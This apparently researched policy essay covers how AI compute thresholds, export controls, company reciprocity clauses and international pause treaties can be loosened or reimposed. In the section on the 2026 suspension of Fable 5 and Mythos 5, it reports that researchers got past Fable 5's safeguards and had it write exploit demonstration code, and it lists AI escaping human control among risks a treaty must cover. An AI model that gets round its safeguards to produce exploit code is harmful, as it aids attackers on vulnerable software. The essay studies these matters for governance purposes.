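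Forecasters agree that the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP will grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

A higher threshold would also come to cover many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The forecast assumes that the computation used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in about 18 months, offsetting a tenfold increase in the threshold.

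### Why a fixed number drifts

A compute threshold's effect changes over time even if the number stays the same. As computation gets cheaper and budgets grow, more models exceed the threshold, so the rule tightens and covers more developers. At the same time, better algorithms let developers build a given capability with less computation, which loosens the rule because more models with that capability fall below the threshold.

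Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP to build today, and the largest training run uses 5 × 10^25. Suppose also that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a capability by a factor of 3 each year, while the largest run grows by Epoch's factor of 4.6. The factor of 3 is an assumption, but it is close to a published estimate. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year.

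A regulator could keep the threshold at the level where the same capability appears, or keep it at a fifth of the largest run.

| Years from now | Threshold that follows the capability | Threshold that follows the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 9.7 × 10^26 |

After two years the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 190, and either could arguably "reflect the state of the art". The regulator can't tell which way to move the number until it knows whether the rule is about a dangerous capability or about the leading developers.

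Suppose defences also improve enough each year that society can safely allow capabilities that would take twice as much computation at today's efficiency. The right threshold still falls by a third each year, because algorithms improve faster than defences. After two years it is 4.4 × 10^24, less than half the original number, but the regulator has loosened the restriction, because the rule now permits models four times as advanced by this measure. Leaving the threshold at 10^25 would have permitted models nine times as advanced, which is more than the defences could handle.

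Measuring capability directly would avoid much of this confusion, but a capability test needs a finished or partly finished model, while a developer can calculate training computation before training starts. However, training computation does not reflect what a model gains from extra computation while it is answering, which is one reason Epoch found reasoning models hard to place.

### American limits on computer exports

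The United States had a similar problem with exports of high-performance computers. It required a licence to sell computers above a performance limit, set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to countries such as China, India and Russia. Presidents raised the limit for civilian buyers in these countries five times in three years.

| Date of announcement or start | Licence threshold for civilian buyers |
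|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The 1996 threshold followed a study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, who proposed two limits for setting a threshold. It should be higher than the performance of computers sold too widely for the government to control, and lower than the performance that important military uses required. If widely sold computers exceeded the performance needed for those uses, the control would no longer serve its purpose.

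In 1996, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained American computers without a licence. Congress responded the next year with a law requiring exporters to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to certain countries. The president could raise this threshold, but the change took effect only 180 days after he sent Congress a report on whether buyers could get similar computers elsewhere, what military uses the computers could have, and how those uses would affect national security.

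The six-month wait was long compared with the pace of the technology. By 1999 a desktop computer, Apple's new Power Mac G4, was fast enough to fall under the export rules. Between July 1999 and January 2002 the licence threshold doubled about every eight months, so the wait lasted most of the time the threshold took to double. President Clinton announced the February 2000 increase within weeks of the previous notice threshold taking effect. Later that year Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

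The reports to Congress were a weak check. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found in 2002 that the report supporting the increase to 190,000 MTOPS did not fully meet the legal requirements. It had warned in 2000 that MTOPS itself was out of date, because a buyer could link many smaller computers into a powerful system. The government replaced MTOPS with a different measure in 2006.

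This agency-style power worked quickly in one direction. The increases sensibly freed exporters from needing licences for ordinary computers, but they followed the market rather than any finding that the military risk had fallen. An AI regulator would face the same pressure once competitors or freely downloadable models offered the restricted capability. Giving way might be right, but the regulator should say that control has failed, not that the world has become safer.

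### California's yearly recommendations

California's legislature kept the power to change its thresholds. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions so that they still describe frontier models and well-resourced developers.

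The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The law also gives preference to simple tests. These are good criteria for a threshold that companies have to plan around, but they favour keeping a compute number even when it has become a poor measure of danger.

The department can't change the definitions itself. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, a developer can be fairly sure that the threshold will stay the same unless legislators vote to change it, but legislators may not act even on a good recommendation.

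### Choosing how the number can change

Drafters who delegate the power to move a threshold should state what the threshold is for. For example, they could instruct the agency to keep it at the level where models can break into more than 4 percent of common programs, and outsiders could check whether the agency had done so. Requiring the agency to decide by a fixed date each year, and to publish its reasons even if it leaves the number unchanged, would also prevent the kind of silence that Article 51 permits.

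An *indexing formula* moves the threshold automatically, which removes most of the agency's discretion. The simplest version multiplies the threshold by a fixed factor each year. Developers can plan years ahead, but errors compound. If the formula assumes that the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year and they actually grow threefold, the threshold is 5.5 times too high after four years.

The formula could instead follow something measurable, such as the power of the best models whose weights anyone can download. The US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which the government rescinded that May, exempted closed models less powerful than those. This exemption, which resembles the lower limit in the 1995 export study, avoids restricting what people can already get, but it lets whichever developer publishes the most capable weights loosen the rule for everyone else. A drafter could also add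 the study's upper limit, so that the agency has to reconsider the whole restriction once freely available models reach the dangerous level.

Stricter tests for loosening than for tightening make sense when a wrong release does far more harm than a wrong refusal, as in the vetted-access example. Requiring stronger evidence is better than adding stages of approval, because extra stages delay a well-supported change as much as a bad one. A very strict removal test can also discourage tightening. A regulator that expects to be unable to take a use off the list may hesitate to add it while the evidence is uncertain, leaving people without protection that it would otherwise have tried for a year or two.

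A *legislative veto* lets elected representatives stop an agency that has gone too far. In the EU's version, either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't veto an agency's decision in this way, so a notice period in American law only gives Congress time to pass a statute, which the president can veto.

A veto also makes promises to loosen less certain. Suppose suppliers will pay for repairs only if they expect the repairs to give them at least a 60 percent chance of a higher threshold. They expect the agency to have a 70 percent chance of raising the threshold if they make the repairs, and no chance if they don't. If they also expect the legislature to block one increase in five, their chance of success falls to 56 percent, and they stop paying for repairs. The legislature could avoid this and still keep its control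 by approving a range in advance. The agency could then raise the threshold within that range whenever the published test supported it, and would need the legislature's consent only to go further.

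## Reciprocal commitments between companies and between states

A national agency can change a threshold for the companies it regulates, but it has no authority over a rival government and often little over foreign companies. If those rivals keep developing what the agency restricts, its own companies may lose their lead while the public gains little protection. A *reciprocal commitment* addresses this by making one party's restraint depend on the restraint of others.

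### Restraint alone and restraint together

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that can each pause frontier AI development or secretly continue it. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to one of the countries.

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

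Gan chose the inputs for illustration. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over advanced AI is worth another 4. The countries split the 4 evenly if they make the same choice; otherwise, the one that advances gets all of it. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff and advancing subtracts 0.8. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

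Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Advancing yields 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the other advances. A pledge to pause if the other does changes nothing by itself, because each country would still gain by breaking it once the other had paused.

The promise would help more if advancing alone were less attractive. Suppose advancing alone were worth only 2.0, perhaps because a country feared losing control of its own AI. Each country would then want to pause if it thought the other was at least 44 percent likely to pause. The two might still race because each doubted that the other would pause, and a public conditional promise could remove that doubt.

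With the payoffs in the table, the countries also need to notice a breach in time to respond. Suppose a country resumes its own programme when it discovers a secret one, which leaves both with 1.0. If the chance of discovery in time is *d*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*d* on average. Once *d* reaches about 32 percent, this is no more than the 2.5 a country gets by not cheating, so fairly weak monitoring can remove the gain from cheating.

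The rival must also believe the threat to resume. In the table, a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by resuming and 0.6 by waiting, so it would resume. But if a race carried a 60 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 40 percent, resuming would be worth only 0.4, so the country would wait. A rival that knew this could advance without expecting the country to resume. A more dangerous race therefore makes a joint pause more valuable, but it can also make the threat that usually enforces the pause less believable.

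Relaxation also has to be reciprocal, because if one country decides the danger has passed and resumes development, the other may have to follow even if it still thinks development is unsafe. A restriction that any party can leave at will lasts only until the most confident party is satisfied that development is safe, while one that requires everyone's consent to relax lasts until the most worried party is also satisfied.

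An agreement that any party can end is less likely to last the more parties it has. If each party independently has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all of them stay for five years is 35 percent with two parties and 7 percent with five.

### When pledges do better than blanket sanctions

A government could instead penalise every developer that cuts corners, whether or not it has made a pledge. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares this approach with penalising only developers that break a pledge.

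In their model, two developers race for a large prize. Each can work safely, which costs money and takes longer, or unsafely, at *s* times the speed. If an unsafe developer wins, there is a chance *q* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Two unsafe developers finish sooner than two safe ones but keep the prize only a share 1 − *q* of the time. When the prize is much larger than any income along the way, the pair does better by working safely if

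*s*(1 − *q*) < 1.

Competition may still favour unsafe work, because a safe developer loses the race to an unsafe one. In the model, developers tend to copy whoever is doing best, so safe work prevails without any rule only if 3*s*(1 − *q*) is below 1. With *s* at 1.5, the value in most of the simulations, this gives three bands.

| Chance of disaster | Better for the two developers together | What competition favours |
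|---|---|---|
| Below 33 percent | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 33 to 78 percent | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Above 78 percent | Safe work | Safe work |

Only the middle band of risk needs a rule. A penalty strong enough to work there also discourages fast development in the lowest band, where such development is beneficial in the model. A regulator that could measure the risk would apply the penalty only in the middle band, but early in a technology's life the size of the risk may be unknown.

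Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to commit to safe work. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and a developer that then cheats suffers a penalty that slows it down. A developer that refuses to commit can work unsafely without a penalty. In much of the middle band, the most successful strategy was to work safely with a partner that had also committed, punish the partner if it cheated, and work unsafely against everyone else, so refusing to commit gave a developer no head start over a rival using this strategy.

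In the lowest band, fast development remained common even when developers could commit in advance. In the middle band, the option to commit reduced unsafe work most clearly where developers lost a lot by punishing others. When punishment was weak, some developers also made the pledge and then broke it. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the punishment.

These results depend on whom a disaster harms. In the model, it costs the winner its gains but harms nobody else. If it also cost outsiders nine times the value of the prize, fast development would be better for society only when the chance of disaster was below about 3 percent, rather than 33 percent. If the chance was between those two figures, developers would have good private reasons to refuse the pledge, and nobody would penalise them for the harm to outsiders.

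Voluntary pledges therefore suit risks that fall mainly on the developers themselves. If releasing an AI system could shut down hospitals, a regulator would need a compulsory rule or a way to make refusing to commit expensive, such as buying only from developers that had committed. In the model, developers can also see unsafe work and punish it in the next round, which would be difficult if a company were training an AI system in secret.

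### Competitor clauses and a matched pledge

AI companies' reciprocity clauses have often been negative, allowing a company to relax its safeguards if a rival does not match them. The second version of Anthropic's scaling policy had such a clause. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities without comparable protection.

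OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than a right to match a rival's safeguards, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it meets them.

The case for such clauses depends on how much protection the rule still provides after the rival's release. If the rival's model already lets attackers do 160 of the 200 units of harm in the vetted-access example, a second release adds only 40. With the benefit still at 10 units, lifting the rule would be worthwhile whenever the chance of inadequate defences was below 25 percent, up from 5 percent in the original example.

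But defenders can use the rival's model too. If it already provides 8 of the 10 units of benefit, a second release adds only 2, and the threshold is 2/40, or 5 percent again. A rival's release therefore justifies a looser standard only if it accounts for a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. The company's loss of customers doesn't count in this calculation, though it may be why the company does the calculation.

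Requiring a company to stay more protective than its rival limits a race to the bottom, because two companies that both follow the rule can't keep undercutting each other. But a third company with very weak safeguards could let both of them drop almost to its level. A better clause would require measuring how much additional harm the company's own release could do, and restoring the company's safeguards if the rival improved.

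Anthropic and OpenAI made a positive reciprocal commitment in September 2026, when OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators. Both have begun to carry it out, Anthropic with Accenture and OpenAI with its four assessors. It is too early to say that either has fully kept the promise, because each company has to keep providing the permanent access it pledged.

This pledge was fairly easy to match. A company that lets in evaluators when its competitors don't bears some cost and embarrassment but can keep developing models at nearly the same speed, whereas a company that pauses alone may lose its customers. Success with evaluators is therefore weak evidence that the same companies would keep a joint pause, and Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge suggests that they would find it much harder.

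Companies that agree to delay releases together may also break American and European competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. An agreement with a real safety purpose might survive a challenge, but its members couldn't be sure in advance. A government could remove the doubt by passing an exemption or by imposing the delay itself.

### How states have left earlier treaties

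States can bind one another by treaty. The treaties Finke surveyed have no criteria for ending them once they have succeeded, so the table lists how a state can leave each one and what has happened in practice.

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice required to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Until at least the end of 1936 | Two years, after which the treaty ended for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
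| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then a decision on extension | Three months | The parties made it permanent in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left |
| Ozone convention and protocol (1985 and 1987) | No end date | One year, after the first four | Nobody has left |
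| START (1991) | 15 years, renewable for five at a time | Six months | It expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | Ten years, extendable by up to five | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | One year, after the first three | The United States left, rejoined and left again |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody has left |

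The Washington Naval Treaty had the most reciprocal exit clause. If one country gave notice that it was withdrawing, the limits on warships ended for every party two years later. When Japan withdrew, the other countries had time to prepare and did not have to keep their fleets small while Japan built a larger one. But the clause also let Japan end the treaty for everyone on its own.

The nuclear treaties in the table let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The departing state makes that judgement itself, so the clause works more as a warning period than as a test. Even the warning can fail, as North Korea showed. It gave notice in 1993 and suspended that notice one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it argued that only one day of notice remained.

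The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state end or suspend a two-party treaty after a serious breach by the other party. In a treaty with more parties, one state's breach can let any other party suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as secret work on a prohibited AI system might well do.

That convention also has a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks the exception might apply to an AI agreement if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had. Drafters who already expect this danger would do better to cover it in the agreement, because a court could find that they had foreseen it and refuse to apply the exception.

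### Two draft exits and Plan A

Finke recommends a temporary agreement and leaves its members to settle the conditions for relaxing it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take nearly the opposite approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to prevent superintelligence until it can be made safe, which could take decades.

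| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | A cap on computation, with the number left open | A ban above 10^24 FLOP, and prior approval above 10^22 |
| Duration | Five years, with a possible extension of two | Unlimited, with a review conference every three years |
| Who can loosen the limit | The parties, on conditions that a new organisation proposes | A technical body or the governing council, subject to a veto by either the United States or China |
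| If they can't agree | The agreement ends unless the parties extend it | The limit stays |
| Notice of withdrawal | Four months | 12 months |
| After withdrawal | The state is free of the cap | The state must have given up or disabled its large chip clusters |

The conditions in Finke's plan would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. A state that wanted to resume development could reject the conditions, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to expire. More cautious states would know this and might accept weak conditions rather than have no agreement.

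Finke based the four months of notice on the risk that an outside state obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre on record took about four months, so a member that gave notice immediately could resume its own training by the time the outsider was ready. The notice period would need to be shorter if construction became faster, and could be longer if members could detect or prevent the chip purchase. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

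Scher and colleagues worry more about members leaving. Their draft would require a departing state to cooperate while others confirmed that it could no longer build dangerous AI. If it later worked towards superintelligence, the draft would authorise other states to respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. A state that left would therefore still be largely bound by the restriction. These terms are meant to stop one exit from releasing everybody else, but they depend on other states being willing to carry out the threat against a nuclear power.

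The draft's promise to loosen the limit is much weaker. It suggests possible conditions but leaves the details open. These include years of success in making AI do what people intend, consensus that the methods would work for superintelligence, and a closely monitored global development project. Amendments would need the consensus of an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Other countries could only make recommendations. Even if every suggested condition were met, a company in India would have no way to get the limit raised.

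The technical body's director-general could change the training limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This emergency route is useful for tightening the limit after a discovery, but it would seldom help to loosen it, because a delay in loosening rarely creates a security risk. The body could also allow larger training runs for specific uses that it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected.

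Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, falls between these two in length. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and each country can see the other's research. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

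Plan A does not rely on a longer pause because its authors expect any such treaty to break down eventually and would rather restart on good terms than in a crisis. They also describe a longer halt, Plan S, which they think "might even be better". A treaty based on Plan A would have to specify what evidence permits the restart and what happens if that evidence is missing in 2040.

### How long a pause can hold

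In Gan's model, a joint pause gets harder to maintain even if both countries obey it. One country is six months behind the other when the pause starts. If it cheated immediately, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it makes most of its progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as it gets closer.

The pause freezes capability, but both countries keep installing chips. Their computing power doubles every six months, and their research speed doubles every year. So the later a country cheats, the faster it advances from the same starting capability, and the less time its rival has to discover the breach and respond.

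Suppose monitoring produces discoveries at an average rate of *m* a month. The chance of discovering a secret programme within *w* months is

1 − e^(−*mw*).

With the payoffs above, cheating is unprofitable only if this chance is at least 32 percent, so *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383. If the time to respond halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring. The model sets each country's monitoring cost at 27*m*. A joint pause is worth 2.5 before this cost and a race is worth 1.0, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring.

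| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up | Discoveries needed per month | Value of the pause after monitoring | Better than a race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The countries are no longer willing to pay when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens after month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can hold until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the countries never agree to pause. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a discovery, the pause can hold only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

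Under these assumptions, even the cheaper monitoring would be far from enough for a five-year pause. The 31.8-month figure assumes a 36-month pause, with a scheduled restart that would arrive before a cheat could catch up. For a 60-month pause, the same equations put the limit at about month 37. Near the end of the five years, a cheat could catch up in little more than a month, and monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of the original amount.

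This does not mean that Plan A would fail in its fourth year, because its pause starts at a much higher level of capability than the one in the example, and nobody has measured the payoffs or the monitoring costs. Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. With his numbers, a leader that waited for the scheduled restart would still be the first to reach the level of top human experts. If losing the lead temporarily did little harm, cheating would be less tempting and the pause could last longer.

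Other changes make the agreement more fragile. If the second country had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months at the start, so the two would not agree at the original monitoring cost. When Gan replaces his illustrative risks with those of the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the threat to resume isn't believable because a race would be too dangerous. Safety research during the pause makes the threat believable later.

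The standard for successful monitoring is also low. Monitoring that meets it would leave a cheater worse off on average, but a country that cheated anyway at the start would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Even if both countries spent the full 1.5 on monitoring, the figure would be 51 percent. A government that feared a single successful breach would want that chance to be much lower.

The exact months are therefore weak evidence for any real treaty, but the mechanism is convincing. If countries keep adding computing power while holding capability constant, they can break out faster. A treaty could offset this by scheduling stronger inspections for later years. It could also require both countries to do the same safety research, which in the example makes cooperation safer and extends the limit from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

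### Computing power stored up during a pause

An agreement could avoid much of this problem by limiting the number of chips as well as their use. Plan A instead has countries build more data centres, partly to support safety research. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve, compares this computing power to dry tinder. If the agreement collapsed, countries could use all of it to race, and the race would move faster than the one they had paused.

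Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that extra data centres would speed up research if the deal broke down and they survived. He supports building them only if secret projects are a serious danger, verification is reliable and the countries can reliably destroy the computing power when the deal ends. The case for building them is that a verified project with more computing power is more likely to stay ahead of a secret one.

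The plan's safeguard is called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. China puts its new data centres in Canada, where American forces could quickly reach them, and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, close to China. If the deal collapses, each country is supposed to destroy its computers before the other can seize them. Each would probably prefer this to handing them over, so the threat is more believable than a promise to destroy computers that are safe at home.

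The safeguard could still fail. A country that expected the agreement to collapse might try to seize its rival's data centre before anyone could destroy it. Hidden chips would also become more valuable once the declared ones were gone. The safeguard, like the rest of the agreement, therefore relies on inspectors having already found nearly all the chips.

A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement, who had helped produce the scenario, preferred a version with tight limits on the supply of chips. He thought it might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if researchers kept finding better algorithms. Scher and colleagues considered removing existing chips. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough computing power for a breakout, but people would lose AI services they already use. Their draft keeps the chips in monitored facilities instead.

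Limiting chips would not be enough if algorithms kept improving threefold a year. After five years, a training run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP could match one that took about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore also bans some AI research. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but they would have to rely on interviews, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find a small group working on a better algorithm.

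## Loosening in stages and keeping the power to reimpose

States are wary of loosening a treaty limit partly because they may be unable to stop a country that has resumed development. A regulator that can quickly restore a restriction can reasonably loosen it on weaker evidence.

### What reversibility is worth

In the vetted-access example, lifting the rule is worth 10 units but does 200 units of harm if defences are inadequate, so the regulator should lift it only if the chance of inadequacy is below 5 percent. If the regulator would notice the attacks and restore the rule after a tenth of the harm had occurred, the loss falls from 200 to 20, and the acceptable chance of inadequacy rises to 10/20, or 50 percent.

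That figure is too high, because restoring the rule also ends the benefits of lifting it. If only a tenth of those benefits arrive before the rule is restored, society ends up 19 units worse off when defences are inadequate. Lifting the rule is then worthwhile only if the chance of inadequate defences is below 10/29, or about 34 percent.

The regulator also has to succeed when it tries to restore the rule. Suppose it fails one time in five, and each failure leads to the full harm. Leaving aside the lost benefits, the average loss is then 56 units and the acceptable chance falls to 18 percent. If the regulator acted instantly but failed just as often, the acceptable chance would rise only to 25 percent, so it should worry more about whether it can restore the rule at all than about saving a few days.

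### What a regulator can take back

A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off users within hours, but it loses that option once it publishes the weights. The US government gave up a similar option when it bought GPS satellites without the feature that could make their signals less accurate.

Access through servers is not fully reversible either. After restrictions return, attackers still know the flaws they found, and a rival may have trained its own model on a huge number of the model's answers, which is called *distillation*. If half of the 200 units of harm came from flaws found in the first few days, even a quick response would leave 100 units of harm, and the acceptable chance of inadequacy could be at most 10 percent.

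In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they should. He assumes a system like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which limits training computation and keeps AI chips in monitored data centres. He rates 15 threats to that system by how reversible they would be.

| Rating | Threats |
|---|---|
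| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips or of new production; training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new methods that need less training computation; developing a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing autonomous models |

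Barnett thinks that developing a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo, even if nobody released it. A government could delete the model but could hardly prove to its rivals that no copy remained. A model that takes 10,000 or more processors to train can run on a few, so inspectors would have to watch much smaller sites. He defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include models that could substantially help someone build a directly harmful one.

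The ratings are one author's judgement, and he accepts that the system matters less to governments content with a lower level of safety. A regulator that wants to suspend one company's cybersecurity model does not need to track the world's chips. His argument applies more directly to a cap on training. If states raise the cap for two years and then return to the old one, the old cap will permit more capable models than it did before, because algorithms will have improved. Restoring the old protection therefore requires a lower cap. States that loosen a cap can at least keep the chip records and the inspectors, which they would need to enforce any later limit.

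### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop giving foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to either model without a licence, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the ban "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not explain why it was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

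Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model that Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, thought the danger was far greater. He said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

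On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria and timeline he would use to end the restriction, and who would decide. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

Lutnick loosened the restriction on 26 June, letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations on a government-approved list and to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

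He withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company reported that the classifier stopped Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. According to DW, Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. In his letter, he reserved the right to consider a new licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

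Much of the basis for these decisions stayed private. Just Security explains that the government does not normally publish letters like the one of 12 June. The public could read this one only because Bloomberg obtained it. In mid-July the exact terms of Anthropic's commitments were still secret. Lutnick's letter contained no criteria for restoring the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic reported that government testers considered both its old and its new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is unclear what standard the old ones had failed.

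### Was the discretion worth it?

The best argument for Lutnick's power is that he can use it quickly. Writing a public rule takes months, while a working jailbreak can spread in hours. The reversibility calculation supports this argument, because a government that can act immediately can let companies release more models. A published list of triggers might also miss the next danger, or a company might use it to stay just short of a suspension.

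Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and had not needed a review by other departments. He added that developers now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary review in the June executive order, according to S&P Global (2026). On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons", according to Geo News' *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, says Anthropic* (2026).

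Critics mostly objected to how the government used the power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system", with no formal testing or agreed thresholds. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if that standard were applied to everyone. The Bloomberg columnist in Mint reported that the ban had alarmed European companies and prompted calls to invest in AI from Europe.

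The legal basis was uncertain too. Commerce relied on export law, but a user who sends a question to a model never receives its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering such a question counts as an export, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. If a court agreed, the government would lose the power it was counting on to reverse a release.

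The need for speed can justify issuing an order without published reasons on the first evening, but it hardly explains why the terms were still secret weeks later. The government could have suspended the model at once and published its standard within a week, leaving out the details of the jailbreak. Without a published standard, companies have to guess how officials feel about them. In September, Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Competitors could not learn from that statement what standard their own models had to meet.

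Customers bear some of the risk that a restriction will return. Spencer Fane advises them to write contracts that cover the sudden loss of a model through government action, and to have a substitute ready. In the vetted-access example, suppliers spend 3 on repairs to gain 5 from a release. Even if they are sure that only the repairs will free the model, and that they will succeed, they won't make them if they see more than a 40 percent chance that the regulator will restore the rule before they earn anything.

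### Discretion, stated triggers and automatic return

| Design | What brings the restriction back | What users can predict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | The regulator decides that it should return | Very little | Blame, politics or favouritism may drive the decision |
| Stated triggers | The regulator confirms a published event | Which events to avoid | The list may omit a new danger |
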